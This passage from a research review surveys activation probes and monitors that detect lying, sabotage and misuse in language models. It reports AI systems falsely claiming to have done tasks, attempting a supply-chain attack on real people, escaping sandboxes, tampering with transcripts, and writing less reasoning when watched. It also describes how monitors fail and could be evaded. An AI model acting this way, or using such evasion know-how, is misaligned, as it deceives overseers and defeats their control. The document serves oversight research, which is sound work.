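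The choice of layer can make this problem worse. For each probe, von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer with the best score on held-out examples from the probe's own training set. For a probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, this rule selected layer 4 of 80. At that depth the probe may have relied on words in the instructions, much as probes can detect "test" prompts after a single layer. The researchers therefore also tried layer 22, which had performed well on an earlier role-play dataset.

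| Test | Layer 4 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| False role-play answers against ordinary honest answers | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| The same answers, all placed after the role-play prompt | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Correct answers that break an instruction | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The deeper layer scored much higher on the first test, where the prompt alone could reveal which answers were false. That advantage disappeared once all the answers followed the same role-play prompt, and on the bracket test the deeper probe did far worse than chance. The deeper layer seems to have made obedience easier to detect, so choosing it by the first score alone would have strengthened the signal for obedience rather than deception.

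The role-play results depend on how one defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual assistant role, even if it fits the character's beliefs. Someone who thinks a model can adopt a character's beliefs might not count these answers as lies. The bracket test avoids this problem because it involves no character.

### Before or after the lie

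As with confidence, the token a probe reads can matter more than the layer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios containing a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to lie. Others gave it only an incentive to lie, and a second model judged whether its answer was deceptive.

Probes worked best at layer 35 of 80 (44% depth). For uninstructed deception, a probe on the response tokens reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on deceptive and honest answers) of 93%. At the same layer, a probe on the last prompt token reached only 53%, barely above chance. A monitor that read this layer only at the last prompt token would therefore have missed nearly all of the signal.

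The probe may have failed at the last prompt token because the model had not yet settled on a deceptive answer. But steering vectors derived from that token worked best, and they could induce or suppress deception even in scenarios without an instruction to lie, so the probe's failure does not show that the token has no influence on deception. On response tokens, a probe could succeed by detecting that the answer contradicts the true fact in the prompt, so its success there is not clear evidence of self-monitoring.

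Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of deception. A probe trained on uninstructed deception had 98% balanced accuracy on instructed deception. In the other direction, Luikham's best result was 89%, from a probe trained on the last prompt token and applied to the response. When probes also had to distinguish fabrication from omission, those trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications. Instructed lies are easy to produce, but they may give a probe an explicit cue that is absent when a model lies unprompted.

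### Reading one model's lies through another

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in which AI agents used simulated email, shopping and other applications. They added pressures such as broken files, usage limits and messages from someone in authority. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its query limit and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

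The researchers replayed transcripts like this through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic probes on its layer-27 activations, one for each of three kinds of deception: falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment and equivocation. They scored each run by the highest score on any of the agent's own tokens. On real Gemini transcripts, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and an alarm combining all three probes had an AUROC of 0.943.

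| False positives allowed per neutral turn | Falsifications caught (37 runs) | Any kind caught (39 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Despite its high AUROC, the falsification probe detected only 7 of the 37 falsified runs at the strictest threshold and 21 at the next strictest. With so few runs, these rates are rough estimates. The false-positive rates are also per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest run has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

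The AUROC does limit how often this could have happened. At the 2% threshold, 43% of falsified runs scored too low to raise an alarm. If a share *f* of the other runs scored high enough to raise one, the other run would outscore the falsified run in at least 0.43 × *f* of all pairs. An AUROC of 0.979 means this happened in only 2.1% of pairs, so *f* was at most about 5%.

These results cannot be interpreted as self-monitoring because GLM was processing a replayed transcript of Gemini's actions. Gemini had reached the query limit and written the false report. The probe may have detected a mismatch between the record of Gemini's actions and the report, but this does not show that Gemini registered its own deception, or at what depth it would have done so. Zhang and colleagues also give no results for other GLM layers, so their work does not show whether another layer would reveal deception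 better than layer 27.

The method could still be useful for oversight, especially when the monitored model's activations are unavailable. Researchers could measure what self-monitoring adds by running two probes on the same lies, one on the model that wrote them and the other on a model that only sees the transcript. If the first probe did no better, there would be little reason to think it was using information about the lying model's own state.

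### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

The most useful lies for such a test are those that can be recognised only by knowing how the model was trained. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to make 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version believes that the user is a woman. It chooses feminine word forms when translating a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

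Two kinds of activation probe did worse on trained-in lies than on prompted lies. The first follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained-in lies. The second reads the token where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?", and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. Some of the failure therefore came from the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. Some of the remaining signal may come from a difference in topic rather than from deception, because the honest comparison answers were about other subjects, such as the user's age or hair colour.

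A better comparison keeps the words the same. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), probes that combine six layers from 30% to 90% depth could distinguish one model's lie from another model's honest denial when both used the same words.

Cooney and colleagues chose the layer for each probe using prompted lies. Another layer might work better for lies a model has been trained to tell, but their experiment does not test this.

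### How much does depth matter?

The clearest test of the effect of training data holds the layer fixed. Von Klinski and colleagues compared two logistic probes that both read layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B at the token that ends the model's turn. They trained the first on simple true and false statements, and the second on those statements plus another topic and questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. AUROC rose from 0.11 to 1.00 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because that test closely resembles the added examples. It also rose from 0.89 to 0.98 on role-play answers that all followed the same prompt, which is better evidence that the second probe had learned something more general.

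The best layer also depended on the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues compared ten probes in Llama 3.3 70B, which used layers ranging from 18 to 36, or 23% to 45% depth. All of these are much shallower than Boxo and colleagues' peak at two-thirds depth, though choosing the earliest of several equally good layers favours shallower ones.

In Moustafa and colleagues' experiment, changing the depth moved the logistic probe's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the test set. Changing the kind of lie had a larger effect. Scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.76 at 20% depth and from 0.13 to 0.84 at 66% depth.

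The best kind of lie to train on also differed. For Convincing Game, exaggerations worked best at 20% depth and fabrications at 66%. For Harm-Pressure Choice, the best kind changed from fabrications to omissions. On Gender Secret, probes did best at both depths without any DolusChat examples. A mixture of all three kinds was never best, so adding variety to a small training set does not guarantee that a probe will learn what the lies have in common.

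Lie detectors that can use the whole network also generalize poorly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, instead of attaching a probe to one layer. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Training on false claims of being unable to handle text-based pictures helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, which also involves hiding an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Choosing a better layer could not have fixed these failures, because the detectors were not limited to one.

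Depth is therefore worth tuning, but mainly after choosing training examples that separate lying from obedience, topic and wording. The middle layers are a reasonable place to start. The final choice of layer should depend on how well the probe detects kinds of lie absent from its training data, since a probe at the layer that looks best on familiar lies can rate honest statements as more deceptive than new kinds of lie.

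A probe for lying may miss some false explanations at every depth. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a star beside an option led models to choose it, but they explained the choice using only the content of the question. The researchers suggest that the process that generates the explanation may not have access to the real reason for the choice. If so, the model gives a false explanation without representing it as false, and the probe would have no signal of lying to detect.

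## Should a monitor read one layer or several?

Reading several layers takes little extra computation, and the designer doesn't have to choose a single depth when the best depth differs between kinds of lie. But the evidence that it improves detection is mixed. Some monitors that AI companies have built for live use read a single layer, and others combine several. How a probe combines token positions can matter at least as much as whether it reads one layer or several.

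### Four designs and their costs

The simplest monitor reads one fixed layer ℓ and gives each token the score w · h_ℓ + b, where w and b are learned. The designer can pick ℓ in advance, or train a probe at each of many layers and keep the one that does best on labelled examples set aside for validation. Either way, the deployed monitor runs only one probe, so it needs the same amount of compute.

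A joined probe places the vectors from k layers end to end and learns weights for all of them together:

score = w₁ · h_ℓ₁ + w₂ · h_ℓ₂ + … + w_k · h_ℓk + b

A joined probe, which reads several layers at once, can extract information that an average of separate probes would miss. Suppose that, along some direction, layer 20 holds only a number T that depends on the topic. Layers 21 to 40 then add a verdict V, which is +1 for "harmful" and −1 for "harmless", so layer 40 holds T + V. If T is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, a probe on layer 40 is right 69% of the time, a probe on layer 20 does no better than chance, and averaging the two doesn't help. A joined probe can subtract layer 20 from layer 40, which leaves V, and be right every time. Real activations are messier, but subtracting one layer from another still isolates what the layers in between added.

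The fourth design is a small transformer that attends over a grid of layers and token positions. With n tokens and k layers, attending over the whole grid at once takes (nk)² comparisons, while attending along the tokens and then along the layers takes kn² + nk². For 100 tokens and six layers, that is 63,600 comparisons instead of 360,000.

The table compares these designs for a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each. The last row uses the size of a probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built.

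| Design | Learned numbers | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed or chosen by validation | 4,097 | 8 KB per token |
| Six layers joined | 24,577 | 49 KB per token |
| Attention over six layers and many tokens | 7,347,969 | 49 KB per token, kept for every token in the window |

Storing the activations for a million-token prompt takes about 8 GB for one layer and about 49 GB for six. A linear probe can discard each vector after scoring it, so storage matters mainly in training.

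Reading more layers can also slow the model's replies. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves a model to users. If a probe has to finish before the model writes its next token, the delay per token is roughly

delay ≈ m × (t_c + t_p)

where m is the number of activations the probe reads at that step, t_c is the time to copy one out of the model, and t_p is the time to run the probe on it. If copying and probing each took 0.05 milliseconds, one layer would add 0.1 milliseconds per token and six layers would add 0.6.

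A probe that only observes can run in the background without delaying anything. In that case, Undercurrent holds activations in a queue that has room for 32 by default and drops the oldest when full. Reading six layers fills the queue in just over five tokens, so a slow probe that reads several layers starts losing data sooner than a slow one that reads a single layer.

### What production monitors read

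Three AI companies have described monitors that detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports research that informed the probes Google runs in public versions of its Gemini model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of the three monitors, which is for Reflection AI's Beam model.

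| Source | Layers read | Text read |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | One fixed layer from the middle of the model | The user's input |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Several, joined in one linear probe | The conversation, token by token as the model replies |
| Alfano and colleagues | The input to layer 26, chosen by validation | Requests, reasoning, replies and tool use |
| Khatri | Whichever layers the operator lists | Whichever tokens the operator lists |

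The clearest support for reading several layers in a production system is a finding by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic that their probe performed worse as it read fewer layers. Reading all the layers took about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token.

Alfano and colleagues tested each of six probe designs at only three layers (23, 26 and 30). Three designs did best at layer 26 and three at layer 30, so the best layer depended partly on the probe design. Their chosen probe is a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. Although it reads only one layer, it takes about 688,000 operations per token, more than Anthropic's joined probe. The two figures come from different models, but they show that a probe's design can affect how much computation it needs more than the number of layers it reads. Both probes need far less computation than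 generating text, which takes Beam roughly 46 billion operations per token.

In practice, a probe slows serving more than one would expect from this arithmetic, because the serving software has to move activations and wait for scores. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the four processors that served Beam cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

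The way a probe combines token positions can matter a lot even when the layer stays the same. Kramár and colleagues at Google hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. In a prompt of a million tokens, a 100-token request contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average. Another probe took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest. It missed only 3% of the attacks, but raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

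A monitor may also not need to read the best layer if a stronger check follows it. Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic and send suspicious conversations to a larger classifier combined with a probe. A false alarm from the first probe leads to a second look instead of a refusal, so designers can set a low threshold for it. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and needed an eighth as much computation as a similar two-stage system without probes.

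### Misuse probes mostly read the request

These layer choices are weak evidence of where self-monitoring signals occur, because a misuse probe can succeed by detecting what the user wants. Google's probes read only the user's input. Alfano and colleagues replayed 1,282 successful attacks on Beam through their monitor, which flagged 1,171 before the answer began and only 24 more during it.

They also trained probes on Beam's activations as it read another model's conversations. When tested on Beam's own conversations, such a probe scored 0.897 on a version of AUROC limited to low false positive rates, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on those conversations. If the probe depended mainly on how Beam represents its own behaviour, training it on another model's behaviour should have lowered the score much more. Most of the signal is probably a judgement about the text, and the middle layers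 tend to hold such judgements in a form that a probe can read.

The monitor can detect harmful passages in the model's own output, but less reliably than it detects harmful requests. At its strictest threshold, it caught 62% of the passages and 71% of the requests. Even the 62% isn't evidence of self-monitoring, because a passage of attack code is recognisable whoever wrote it.

### The FIBS study

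Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of probes that combine layers. Their October 2026 study covers lying and sabotage, where a signal about the model itself could matter more.

The FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) training dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them ending in a false statement. About three quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Another 18% include lies that models told in deception games, under pressure, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned. The labels depend on the text, not on the model reading it, so researchers can use the same data to train probes for any model.

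The sabotage data was used only to test the probe. AI agents worked on ordinary tasks in two simulated settings, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and in some runs they also had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. Another model marked the step where each agent first acted on those instructions. The probe had to flag that step and every later one, without flagging earlier steps or honest runs.

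To give the probe a consistent token position to read, the researchers added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's two scores. This requires the monitored model to process the extra question with both answers. Anthropic had built a middle-layer probe in 2024 from "yes" and "no" answers to a similar question.

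All four probes read the same six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The two simpler designs read only the last token. They train a separate probe for each layer, either linear or with one hidden layer (an MLP), and average the scores. The covariance probe joins the features from all six layers at each token of the added question and answer, then measures how they vary together across those tokens. The axial probe is the small transformer described above.

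The table shows the share of sabotage steps each probe caught in SHADE-Arena with 1% false positives.

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over layers | 16.1% | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP, averaged over layers | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 32.9% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 38.6% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The two more complex probe designs caught about twice as many sabotage steps as the MLP probes in Kimi K3, but fewer than either the linear or the MLP probes in Nemotron-3 Ultra. The differences in AUROC were smaller. The four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models, while on Kimi K3 the two complex designs scored 0.98, the MLP probes 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89.

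A better fit to the training data did not guarantee better detection of sabotage. On held-out FIBS conversations, the axial probe for Nemotron-3 Ultra had an AUROC of 0.999, while the individual linear probes averaged 0.969. But together, the linear probes caught 50% more sabotage steps than the axial probe.

These results can't show how much a monitor gains from reading several layers instead of one, because even the simplest design averages over six layers. The complex probes also read more tokens. Size alone does not explain their lead in Kimi K3, where the MLP probes have 11 million parameters in total and the axial probe has 8 million. To separate the effects of layers and tokens, researchers could give the axial probe one layer at a time and train a joined linear probe on only the last token.

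The results on lies were similarly uneven. The complex probes did consistently better when a hint in the prompt had led a model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question. On politically censored answers from Chinese models, all four designs scored at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. For eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 from comparing the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No".

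Adding training data improved sabotage detection more steadily, with no sign of levelling off even at the full set of about 153,000 conversations. A designer with limited time may therefore gain more from collecting varied examples than from combining layers in a more elaborate way.

### How luck can choose a layer

Testing many layers and reporting the best score makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a model has 60 layers, none of which carries the signal, and a researcher tests a probe at each one on 100 validation cases, half of them positive. Every probe is guessing, so its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points:

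√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

If the layers' errors are independent, the highest of 60 such scores is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average:

0.50 + 2.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.62

The best layer therefore scores about 62% by luck. There is an 82% chance that at least one layer reaches 60%, a score a researcher could easily mistake for a weak signal.

In a real model, each layer passes most of its contents to the next, so probes on different layers tend to make the same mistakes. If the 60 layers behaved like ten independent ones, the best would score about 58%. More validation cases also help. With 1,000 cases and 60 independent layers, the best score would be about 54%.

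A separate test set removes the inflation. The chosen layer would score about 50% on new cases, because its earlier high score was due to chance. This works only if the researcher does not use the test scores to choose again. Alfano and colleagues tried 648 combinations of probe design, layer and training settings, so some could have scored well by chance. But they chose among them using 6,390 validation conversations and reported results on 6,282 others.

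Using a separate test set corrects the score of the probe chosen in validation, but it doesn't improve the choice itself. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best in validation. Its test error was typically only 0.003 lower than the median version's on their weighted scale, while the best probe design beat a basic linear one by 0.039. The version with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they chose, partly because their validation cases differed from the test cases.

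### Placing a monitor

The evidence supports placing a monitor in roughly this order:

1. **Define the signal.** Decide whether the monitor should detect a harmful request, harmful help or a statement the model believes is false, and label the training examples accordingly. In one of Alfano and colleagues' comparisons, probes trained with a label for each short passage scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, against 0.641 for probes trained with one label per conversation. The second kind did slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm at all.

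2. **Choose the token position.** A monitor for requests should read the user's message, while a monitor for errors or lies has to wait until the model has made its claim. If no natural position works, an added question can provide one, as in the FIBS study.

3. **Sweep depth at that position.** Train single-layer probes every few layers, and a joined probe on layers spread through the middle and upper parts of the network. Keep the joined probe only if it does better on cases that played no part in choosing between them. The last few layers are a poor default for self-monitoring signals, since some of these weaken sharply just before the output.

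4. **Check for prompt cues.** Compare the chosen probe with a classifier that sees only word counts and with a probe on the token vectors before the first layer. Then test it on pairs of cases that have the same wording but different labels.

5. **Test on new kinds of case.** Leave whole categories out of training instead of a random sample of examples. When Alfano and colleagues trained their monitor only on synthetic attacks, it scored 0.937 on new attacks from the same source but 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside suppliers. Adding examples from those sources raised the second score to 0.836.

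6. **Fix the false positive rate.** Set the threshold on harmless conversations like those the monitor will see, and count false alarms per conversation, not per turn. A threshold that Alfano and colleagues set to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations flagged 2.5% of synthetic ones and 6.9% of those from real use in the test set. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds in the sabotage table on the test steps themselves, so those results are useful for comparing probes but may overstate how well they would work in service.

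7. **Repeat after each training change.** A probe learns directions in one version of a model, and further training can move the signal or change what the middle layers hold. Run the old probe on a fixed test set first to see whether it still works. Then repeat the sweep, because retraining the probe only at its old layer would miss a signal that has moved to another depth.

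## What does reading internal layers add to oversight, and where can it fail?

Most monitors of AI agents read text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical setup, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while planning them. That reasoning is useful to an overseer only if the model needs to write its thoughts down and doesn't adjust them for a reader. Both conditions are becoming less likely to hold, which is the main reason overseers want to read the model's activations as well.

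### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.

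An outside test on a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

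Some of this change comes from ordinary progress in predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so they can't easily avoid improving unwritten reasoning as well.

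The same study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. This complicates OpenAI's more reassuring finding from March 2026 that models were surprisingly poor at such control and got worse at it with more post-training and longer thinking. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

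A monitor that reads only actions can also miss dangerous behavior. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so these figures measure what the model can do when told to escape and are little evidence of how often it would try.

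Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier versions, 凤凰网科技 reports. Developers can also make a monitor less informative by training a model against it.

Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. The quantity they reward is the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y:

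I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict with 90% accuracy whether an answer will be unsafe, it supplies about 0.53 bits. If the reasoning looks the same before safe and unsafe answers, it supplies none. The training needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, including one that had been trained against a monitor. It also helped probes predict unsafe responses in models with undamaged reasoning. However, the reward does not by itself require plain language, so a private code that predicted the output equally well would score the same.

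Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly because of these trends. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitoring activations more urgent.

### What the J-lens finds in misaligned models

The J-lens is well suited to this problem because silent reasoning depends heavily on the states the lens reads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a model with those states suppressed can still write fluently and understand its input, but struggles with more complex reasoning. So if models do more of their reasoning silently, some of what disappears from the text should be readable in the middle layers.

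When told to "count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted to five, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In tests of the model's alignment, the lens showed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the output did not express them.

Gurnee and colleagues also audited two models deliberately trained to misbehave. The first had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its readouts contained "reward" and "bias". The second tended to write malicious code, and its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick". Such models are useful for testing an auditing method because researchers know what it should find.

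Finding an unknown problem would be harder. Someone who already knows that a model exploits biased scoring will recognise "bias" in a readout as important, but the word would also appear when a model without this problem reads about statistics. "Secretly" is more suggestive, but it might also appear when a model reviews somebody else's malicious code. An auditor would need to compare readouts from the suspect model and an earlier version on the same prompts, and look for words that became more common without an obvious cause in the text. These words are leads, and the auditor still has to show that the concept behind a word affects what the model does, for instance by removing the concept and checking whether the behaviour changes.

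Readouts can also reveal less than written reasoning once did, because the lens only lists words without showing how one step leads to the next.

Internal signals can still add information that a model's text lacks. In Sonnet 4.5, an internal "BUT" that the model didn't write appeared before replies that argued smoothly for an option it had rejected. A probe on Gemma was much better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which of its errors it would flag.

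### Why a silent band does not show that a model is safe

The main limit of the J-lens is that practised or automatic behaviour, like Sonnet 4.5's fluent Spanish, may not pass through the layers' reportable contents. If training made a model equally fluent at inserting a certain flaw into code, the model might do so without any word for "flaw" or "secret" appearing in the lens.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, and a monitor raises false alarms in 2% of the others. The table compares misbehaviour that the model has to reason about, which the monitor catches 60% of the time, with habitual misbehaviour, which it catches 10% of the time.

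| Kind of misbehaviour | Chance of misbehaviour after an alarm | Chance of misbehaviour after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned (60% caught) | 61% | 2.1% |
| Habitual (10% caught) | 21% | 4.6% |

Silence cuts the risk of reasoned misbehaviour by more than half but hardly changes the original 5% risk of habitual misbehaviour. An overseer who doesn't know which kind to expect therefore can't tell how reassuring the silence is.

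Written reasoning probably misses habits too, since a model doesn't need to write out a plan for something it does by habit. If so, adding the J-lens to a monitor that reads text would do little to catch them, and an overseer would have to rely on the model's actions. A trained probe is more likely than the lens to detect a habit because it can use any part of an activation, but its designers need labelled examples, which they may not have if nobody has noticed the habit.

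Mistaken beliefs create a different problem. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, with invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

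If the model represented its targets as simulated when it acted, a probe for lying would have had no lie to detect. The J-lens might have shown words such as "fake", but these also appear when a model correctly recognises a test. Researchers could compare the model's activations during the attack with those when it answers the direct question. If the activations marked the targets as real in both cases, the stated justification would look like an excuse. If they did so only when someone asked, the failure would be closer to careless or motivated reasoning, which a deception monitor would be unsuited to detecting.

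### Can a model change the signals being read?

OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网科技 reports. Activations might be harder for a model to adjust than its written reasoning, because it needs many of them to do its work.

The most direct evidence comes from neurofeedback, a method borrowed from experiments in which people learn to control a measurement of their own brain activity. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, chose a direction in a model's activations and showed the model example sentences, each labelled by where the model's activations for that sentence fell along the direction. They then tested whether the model could predict the label for a new sentence and whether it could shift its activations towards either label.

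Models could monitor and control their activations to some extent. They did better with more examples, with directions that had a clear meaning, and with directions that accounted for more of the variation in their activations. The directions they could monitor made up only a small part of the activation space. This is only partly reassuring, because designers of safety probes tend to look for directions with a clear meaning, such as honesty or harm, which are easier for models to control.

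Singh and colleagues found that the words of the prompt can be enough to predict such labels, so the prediction results may not show that a model has any special access to its own states. A model might also control a direction indirectly. If the examples suggest that the label concerns morality, the model can focus on moral subjects, which will change the activation.

That objection matters a great deal for whether models introspect, but much less for whether they can evade a monitor. A probe for harmful intent would fail just as badly if a model lowered the reading by thinking about something wholesome. The important question for oversight is whether the model can lower the reading while still carrying out the harmful task. Researchers could test this by giving a model a task that requires the monitored state, asking it to keep the reading low, and measuring its success at both.

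Suppressing a thought on request seems difficult, since Sonnet 4.5 almost never kept a forbidden concept out of the lens. But the instruction named the concept, which made it hard to avoid. A model that decided on its own to hide something would not have this problem.

A probe can decode signals that the model doesn't use. If a signal merely accompanies a behaviour, the model can lose the signal and still behave the same way. Losing a signal that later layers depend on to produce the behaviour should disrupt it, which makes the monitor harder to evade. Designers of monitors should therefore prefer signals that interventions have shown to affect the behaviour in question. Even these signals offer limited protection, since training could move the same information to a direction that the probe doesn't read.

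Training can change what a monitor reads from a model's internal layers, even when developers are not targeting the monitor. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained its behaviour there, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. Removing those concepts from the activations largely undid the improvement, so the words reflected states that the model was using.

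This supports the view that the lens reads something important. But after such training, "honest" might appear in many conversations, and a monitor that treated the word as a sign of good behaviour would need recalibrating. It is also unclear whether training a model to recite principles it did not act on would make the same words appear in the lens.

### What outside evaluators need

An incident at OpenAI shows what investigators lose without access to a model's internals. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and that METR found successful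 tampering, all of it small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

The most obvious missing safeguard was monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, not their activations. OpenAI says it already used such a monitor elsewhere, and that running it on these agents would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Access to the model would have mattered more for the investigation afterwards.

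Investigators who have the same version of the model and the full text it processed can run that text through the model again and recover nearly the same activations at any layer and position, even if no one recorded them originally. They could then check whether a state associated with deception appeared before a particular false statement. This works only if the developer keeps the model available and the transcripts intact. If an agent has altered a transcript, replaying it would produce activations for the altered text. Replaying the text through a different model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemini's transcripts, can help find suspicious passages but can't recover the original model's states.

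To use internal readings, outside evaluators need permission to run the model and read its activations, or at least to choose which layers and positions the developer reads for them. The second arrangement protects the developer's secrets better, but evaluators then depend on the developer to run the right version and return complete results. They could check this by including cases whose correct readings they already know.

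Reporting is a less demanding requirement. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report that draws on 25 expert interviews, recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. Some of this information may reach regulators. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) describes how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI brings such information into reports that developers file with the EU's AI Office.

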